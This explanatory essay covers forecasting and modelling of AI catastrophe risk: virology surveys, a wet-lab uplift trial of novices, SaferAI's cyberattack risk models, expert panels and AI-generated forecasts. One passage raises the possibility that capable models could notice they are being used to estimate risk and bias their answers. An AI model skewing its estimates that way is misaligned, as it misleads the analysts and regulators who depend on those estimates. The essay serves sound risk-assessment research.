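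In the table, the experts gave a higher risk for a good test score than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the second is much closer to an epidemic. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts treated success on the test as nearly equivalent to practical ability.

### A condition met years early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

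The experts' figures imply that they thought AI was unlikely to pass the test in time. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes at 1.5%, can give at most a 20% chance of a pass, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the risk without a pass were 0.25%, the implied chance of a pass would be only 4%. The calculation is rough because it uses group medians, but it is consistent with the late dates that participants gave.

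Once o3 had passed, anyone who still held the median views should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%. But when FRI surveyed another panel later in 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. This may be because the second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, or because some members hadn't heard about o3. People who imagine AI passing a hard test may also imagine many other abilities that would normally come with it, and so find the real event less alarming.

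### 153 novices in a laboratory

FRI ran the second survey because Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was testing whether language models help novices with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

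Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

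Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The models did seem to help people get further. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that needed more specialised advice, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to think them less useful,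 while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The effect on a whole sequence of tasks can't be calculated by multiplying the effect on one task. Cubing 1.42 for the three core tasks gives 2.9, but the estimate for the core sequence from Hong and colleagues' model was only 1.32. One reason may be that the same able people tend to pass every task, in which case the effect on the whole sequence is close to the effect on its hardest task.

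### What the forecasters expected

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
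| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that language models would raise the completion rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that they would double it.

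Biologists have long disagreed about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily learn from a text. The low completion rates in both groups suggest that such knowledge matters a good deal, at least for novices who have only eight weeks.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. But the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, which may explain some of the greater agreement.

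Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would respond to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of people succeeded with the internet alone and 25% with language models, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

We can use these answers to estimate roughly how much of the risk the forecasters linked to novices. If a share s of the risk is proportional to novices' success rate and the rest doesn't depend on it, a fivefold rise in that rate multiplies the total risk by 1 − s + 5s. Setting this equal to 0.7/0.3 gives s = 33%. The same calculation for a tenfold rise, from 5% to 50%, gives 37%. The forecasters answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on what novices could do. The rest could come from trained biologists, states or laboratory accidents, which the survey counted as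 "human-caused".

### Which link each result tests

The troubleshooting test shows whether a model can answer difficult questions about experiments, and the trial shows whether novices with a model can carry out laboratory work. An estimate of the total risk also needs to cover three things that neither study measures: how many people want to cause an epidemic, how well safeguards and the police stop them, and how far a disease would spread.

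*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, combines a result about ability with the other links, drawing on historical cases and expert judgement. Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-point increase implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on a death toll that no laboratory trial can check.

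The trial provides evidence about the first part of his supposition. A standard calculation from its completion rates gives a 95% range for the effect of language models, from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. A 10-point increase is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, although the tasks were only a stand-in for the real work. Someone with more time, training or money, or a better model, might benefit more.

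Newer evidence comes mainly from written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without them. In Anthropic's own 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The forecasters in the second FRI survey expected 7% of participants with language models to complete the core tasks if the earlier trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

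### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Epidemics caused by people are too rare to provide much data, but criminals attack computer networks every day. SaferAI, a research organisation, has used the resulting data to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

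Each model calculates the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, much like the chance of a path through a reactor event tree. The analysts list the steps, and experts estimate the chance of each one, assuming the attacker has completed the step before. The analysts first use crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate these figures for a world in which AI is of little use to attackers. They then estimate how the figures would change as AI improved.

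The analysts measure improvement with two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies offered rewards. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each. For each task, an expert imagines an AI that can solve that task and all the easier ones, and estimates what attackers could do with its help.

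### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one of the nine models, which describes criminals who break into a small company, steal its files and lock them until it pays a ransom.

The experts first studied the question alone. For each figure, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They also wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the experts' disagreements, after which each expert privately gave a second and final set of answers.

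Unlike Cooke's method, IDEA lets experts choose a range and then say how sure they are of it. Murray and colleagues cite research suggesting that this reduces overconfidence. But they had no seed questions, so they gave all nine experts equal weight.

The following chain has invented numbers and only three steps.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
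| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $59 million | 3.0 |

Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts, and 5% succeed (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). With AI, they make 3,000 attempts, and 9% succeed. Together, the changes triple the damage, although no single factor doubles.

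The table uses only best guesses, while the real models also use the experts' ranges. Suppose an expert puts the chance of getting in with AI's help at 30% and is 80% confident that it lies between 20% and 45%. The analyst fits a curve that peaks at 30% and has 80% of its probability in that range. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies them. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible totals.

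Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert can give a different total from averaging the experts on each factor first. If one expert thinks AI will double each of the four main factors and another thinks it will change none of them, their totals are 16 times and 1 times the starting risk, which average 8.5 times. If the analyst averaged the two experts on each factor first, every factor would rise by half and the total would be only 5.1 times the starting risk.

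### Faults in the experts' answers

One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues think the expert probably ignored the starting value. Another expert gave identical estimates for all five tasks of a benchmark, from the easiest to the hardest. This expert may have judged the benchmark irrelevant to the factor, or may have stopped thinking about each estimate because there were 50 to make.

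The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. The experts could also have held different views, since nobody had yet seen what criminals would do with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

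Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for others. An expert who gives a narrow range around a guess far from the average may be overconfident, or may know something the others don't. The analysts couldn't tell which because they didn't have the true values.

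### Language models as stand-in experts

The human experts covered only one of the nine models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Humans and Claude both made estimates for the ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, figures 70% lower for just two factors reduce the total to about one-eleventh. In some cases, the human estimates produced an increase in total risk from AI more than ten times larger than Claude's did.

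Claude also made a logical error. For some factors, it estimated that an AI that could solve a hard task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although the prompt said the stronger AI could solve those too. The five imaginary experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the same language model produced all five sets of answers.

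In two of the eight models that relied on Claude, AI at the level of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to explanations in which AI tools misled or slowed down skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges Claude gave. Suppose an attack without AI usually causes $100,000 in damage, but one in ten causes $2 million, so the average is $290,000. If Claude then estimates the damage with AI at $90,000 to $130,000, with an average of $110,000, the expected damage falls by 62%, even though the typical attack does more damage. It falls only because Claude's range leaves out the rare, very costly attacks.

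Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions. They expect language models to become useful estimators as their forecasting improves, because experts who understand both AI and cybersecurity are scarce and slow to recruit. Jackson and colleagues point out that using models this way is circular, since the estimates come from the kind of system whose danger the analyst wants to measure. More capable models might detect that they are being used to estimate risk and bias their answers. Comparing their answers with measured results would catch some of these errors, but agreement between models and human experts wouldn't show that either group was right.

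### From a benchmark score to an attack

The most disputed part of these models is the inference from an AI's ability to solve benchmark tasks to its ability to help real criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors, so they relied on expert judgement. They also had no suitable benchmark for some steps, such as deceiving an employee, so they had to assume that skill at hacking tasks gave some indication of skill at these too.

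Benchmark scores could overstate or understate the risk from misuse. A criminal has to avoid the police, pay for equipment and deal with defenders who react, none of which a benchmark puzzle measures. But a single step may be all that stops many attackers, and an AI that made that step easy could increase the number of successful attacks far more than its average score would suggest.

Mid-2025 models matched expert virologists on a test but didn't clearly help novices finish laboratory work, which is a reason not to read too much into test scores. The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect, because a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, while an AI can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself. Murray and colleagues would like trials that compare attackers' success with and without AI. Such trials are expensive, and nobody could realistically run one on state espionage.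 They also can't measure AI systems that don't exist yet, which is one reason to use benchmarks in forecasts.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so safeguards have no effect, and that defenders don't improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers it.

Cyberattacks are common enough that analysts could eventually compare a forecast of total damage with the damage that occurs. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers should review it. The comparison would be rough because many victims keep attacks secret and published estimates of the same losses differ widely.

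### Validation without catastrophes, and a duty without a method

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts for their 2026 list of open problems. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so it isn't an independent review of SaferAI's approach, but it discusses the difficulties openly. Analysts can't check a model against past AI catastrophes because there haven't been any, and the purpose of such models is to help prevent them.

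The paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. For example, an analyst could compare the result of Hong and colleagues' trial with the figure a model uses for novices' success. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the total changes. If the total hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. A model can pass these checks and still be wrong, but the checks show which inputs most need better evidence.

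Dependence between the inputs is harder to check. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI's models account for some of this dependence by tying several steps to the same benchmark score. Adding every possible link would require many more expert judgements, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45, and the extra detail could make a poorly supported estimate look precise.

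Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Models that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be all a company choosing between safeguards needs to know. But a regulator checking whether the risk is below a fixed limit needs the total. It also has to account for omissions, since a model that covers only some kinds of attack gives something closer to a minimum than a full estimate.

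The European Union already requires some of this work. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers estimating and modelling "systemic" risks from the most advanced AI models. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, according to Jackson and colleagues, doesn't define it, and researchers haven't agreed on a definition either. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover the four kinds of risk that the Code treats as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Analysts don't yet have a shared catalogue of the steps to model for the other three, so two companies could assess the same danger using different steps and produce totals that a regulator can't compare.

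## Expert panels and AI forecasters on AI catastrophe, 2025 and 2026

Expert surveys also give estimates of AI risk that are hard to compare. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert on another panel put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the organisers asked and how they combined the answers, though the two panels may well disagree about the danger too.

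### Eighteen risks above 10%

Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech ran the 2025 survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers used the Delphi technique, with three rounds between September and November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm for the five risks the panel rated most severe overall.

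| Risk | No new measures | 95% interval | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

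The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the whole panel might be from the truth. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so another sample might have changed the count of 18. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move risks across it.

Pragmatic measures cut some of the averages by about half. But the researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another a worldwide licensing system. They also didn't ask which measures would work.

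### A million deaths or 800 million

In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The 2026 panel used the usual threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. A financial or political disaster would count only if it also killed that many people.

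The financial threshold may be the easiest of the Delphi study's thresholds to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because estimates suggested that some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This suggests that an expert could add up many separate losses instead of imagining one huge event. The change also left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses still stopped at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

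Cybercrime shows how quickly such losses can add up. People reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the 2026 panel expected that, if AI progressed slowly, reported losses would reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise steadily between those dates, the total from 2026 onwards passes $100 billion in 2029. AI will cause only part of this, but the figures leave out losses that victims don't report or that occur in other countries.

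### Averages, overlaps and volunteers

The Delphi figures are means, while the 2026 panel's are medians. A few very worried experts can raise a mean well above the median, as happened in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years, respondents gave a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, the median for dangerous capabilities would be about 7% instead of 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues do say that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was.

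The 18 risks also overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance that at least one of the five risks in the table leads to catastrophe is therefore unclear:

| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The less likely ones happen only alongside the likeliest | 21.5% |
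| They are independent | 63% |
| No two ever happen together | 90% |

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, summarised the result in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This is correct as a minimum, since the chance of any catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind. But a reader could easily mistake it for the panel's estimate of the combined probability.

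Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the averages don't all come from the same people. Public forecasting platforms have the same problem because users choose which questions to answer. A platform could show a 10% chance of an AI disaster and a 12% chance of an AI disaster involving a cyberattack because the people who answered the narrower question were more worried. The two numbers would contradict each other even if each user's own forecasts were consistent.

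The way the researchers recruited the experts may have raised the estimates further. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 people invited through the two channels the researchers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, especially about the risks they specialise in. The order of the risks changed when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th for severity among the experts who had rated it.

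Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. Two of its staff were on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Two people out of 272 could hardly have changed the averages, and Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the analysis.

The 2026 forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. FRI looked for prominent people in each field, not for specialists in AI risk.

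In LEAP's first three surveys, forecasts differed little between professions. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would have done so by chance. Individual experts differed much more. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Adding more economists would therefore probably change LEAP's medians less than adding more people who already worry about AI.

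### Asking about a smaller disaster

FRI also asked LEAP about a disaster closer to the Delphi definition, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability by 2031 of about

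0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters. The experts' 15.5% is about 50 times their 0.3% estimate for a global catastrophe by 2030, so the definition of the event explains much of the difference between the two panels.

That probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Delphi experts gave four of the risks in the table figures above 15.5%, even though LEAP's question covered every kind of AI-driven event and required only 50 deaths instead of a million. The Delphi definition included political and gradual harms, and the researchers reported means, both of which may have raised the figures. The Delphi experts may also have been more worried. The two surveys don't show how much each factor contributed.

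The thresholds also weighed deaths against money differently. The Delphi study equated $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while LEAP's question equated it with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. Delphi experts could therefore most easily imagine reaching the threshold through financial losses, and LEAP forecasters through an accident or attack that killed a few dozen people. LEAP's forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

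The 15.5% is approximate, because the product of two medians can be higher or lower than the median of the experts' individual products. FRI could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each expert's two estimates first and then taking the median.

### If AI progresses quickly

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked for forecasts of global catastrophe conditional on how far AI had progressed by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' answers with their unconditional forecasts from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

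| AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Unconditional | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

FRI summarised this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In absolute terms, the increase is largest for 2100, at 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for 2030.

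In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe. AI's share therefore depends on what counts as "caused by AI", since a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system could be classed as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or both.

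A forecast conditional on rapid AI progress describes what to expect after learning that progress was rapid, not what speeding it up would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes this distinction about policy questions in general.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will be in an AI race. In a race, rapid progress has a 40% chance and the risk of catastrophe is 6%. Without a race, rapid progress has a 10% chance and the risk is 1%. The speed of progress has no effect on the risk in either case. But rapid progress is more likely in a race, so the risk given rapid progress is 5%, compared with 3% otherwise. In this example, slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

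LEAP's experts reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, so at least some of the fivefold difference reflects what they think rapid progress would cause. The rest may reflect things that tend to accompany rapid progress, and a government deciding whether to slow AI down would need to know how large each part is.

Readers can also use the table to estimate how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional forecasts would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress using the 2030 column, 25% using 2050 and 38% using 2100. A consistent person's three answers would match, because every column refers to progress by 2030. The mismatch may come from comparing medians or from leaving out a moderate scenario. FRI had published a figure of 23% in 2025, but it wasn't a probability, so its closeness to the first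 two answers doesn't support them.

### When a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025, FRI reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the LEAP survey, however, experts had estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. In the same way, people with very different beliefs about AI could all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid":

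| Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the forecaster in the middle row gives a share equal to the probability, because that forecaster expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

FRI asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the organisers can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that this was an appeal to the wisdom of crowds, and at first defended calling the results probabilities. After the blogger titotal also raised the point, FRI corrected the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid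 scenario.

The correction fixed the description, but nobody knows how the respondents had understood the question. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress without noticing that FRI had asked for something else. A later LEAP question avoided this confusion by asking for a probability, though still one about the panel's opinion. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that FRI asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

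Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI handling half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. Respondents had no slower option, and the wording might have led them to treat this much progress as a minimum. The author replied that "best match" also covered slower futures, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. FRI didn't test other versions of the question, so the size of any effect is unknown.

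Small changes in wording have had large effects elsewhere. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' forecasts implied a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Bouchard cites this 69-year gap as a wording effect, while the LEAP author thinks people can reasonably distinguish tasks from occupations. But an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so such a large gap is hard to justify. In the same survey, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control advanced AI.

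### Do worried people forecast AI well?

A survey about AI progress in 2025 gives some evidence on whether people who worry about AI misjudge the technology. Its respondents forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match humans at everything would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030.

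This makes it harder to dismiss these respondents as people who don't understand where AI is going. But it does little to show whether their estimates of catastrophe are right, since someone can predict a test score correctly and still be wrong about what a more capable system would do. Short-run accuracy also had no clear connection with views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because it asks the same people about near-term events and about catastrophe. For example, its experts expect the FBI to report $31 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI is progressing rapidly, and $25 billion if it isn't. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* criticises such probabilities but welcomes LEAP, and one of its authors advises the panel.

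Some LEAP questions will need careful reading when the results arrive. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI didn't count the order, because Anthropic had already released the models.

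### Four AI models give their own forecasts

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a website that publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. According to the site, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models forecast every week, covering far more dates and levels of harm than a human panel could manage without getting tired.

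FRI chose the four models that scored highest on an index of general AI ability, taking no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The published forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts. The table compares the launch figures with LEAP's.

| Global catastrophe | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
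| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Subtracting the AI figures from the totals gives a rough estimate of the risk from everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics. This is 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the models by 2050, and 5% and 6.7% by 2100. The two sets of non-AI estimates are therefore roughly similar, and nearly all of the difference between the totals for 2050 comes from AI.

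The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5, slightly below LEAP's experts, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts. Since neither of those can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%, so three of the models gave at least 4.5%. With so few models, replacing one can change the median noticeably even if nothing has happened in the world.

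The models' forecasts also imply that the danger will rise sharply. Their median for the 12 months after the launch was 0.01%, which leaves 0.46% for the remaining three years and four months to the end of 2030. That is about 0.14% a year, or some 14 times the first year's risk. When the forecasts assumed faster progress, with AI ability in March 2027 at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. That would take the headline figure from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

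In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports the AI forecasters' figure for 2050 as less than 5%, while the launch post gives 6%. The forecasts run weekly, so the figure may have fallen by the time he wrote, and any figure quoted from AIRO needs a date.

### The argument from accuracy

FRI takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict real events. The questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model in October 2025.

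By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If Google DeepMind's entry were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 14% of the time. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the figure was 41%. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

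The comparison also relies on old human forecasts, because FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable, since earlier research found teams more accurate than individuals. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can make several attempts and that many questions suit systems good at handling data. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

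A harder problem is that AI systems may score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared the entrants with those prices in August 2026. Among forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the price at the usual 5% level by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human forecasters hadn't clearly beaten the price either.

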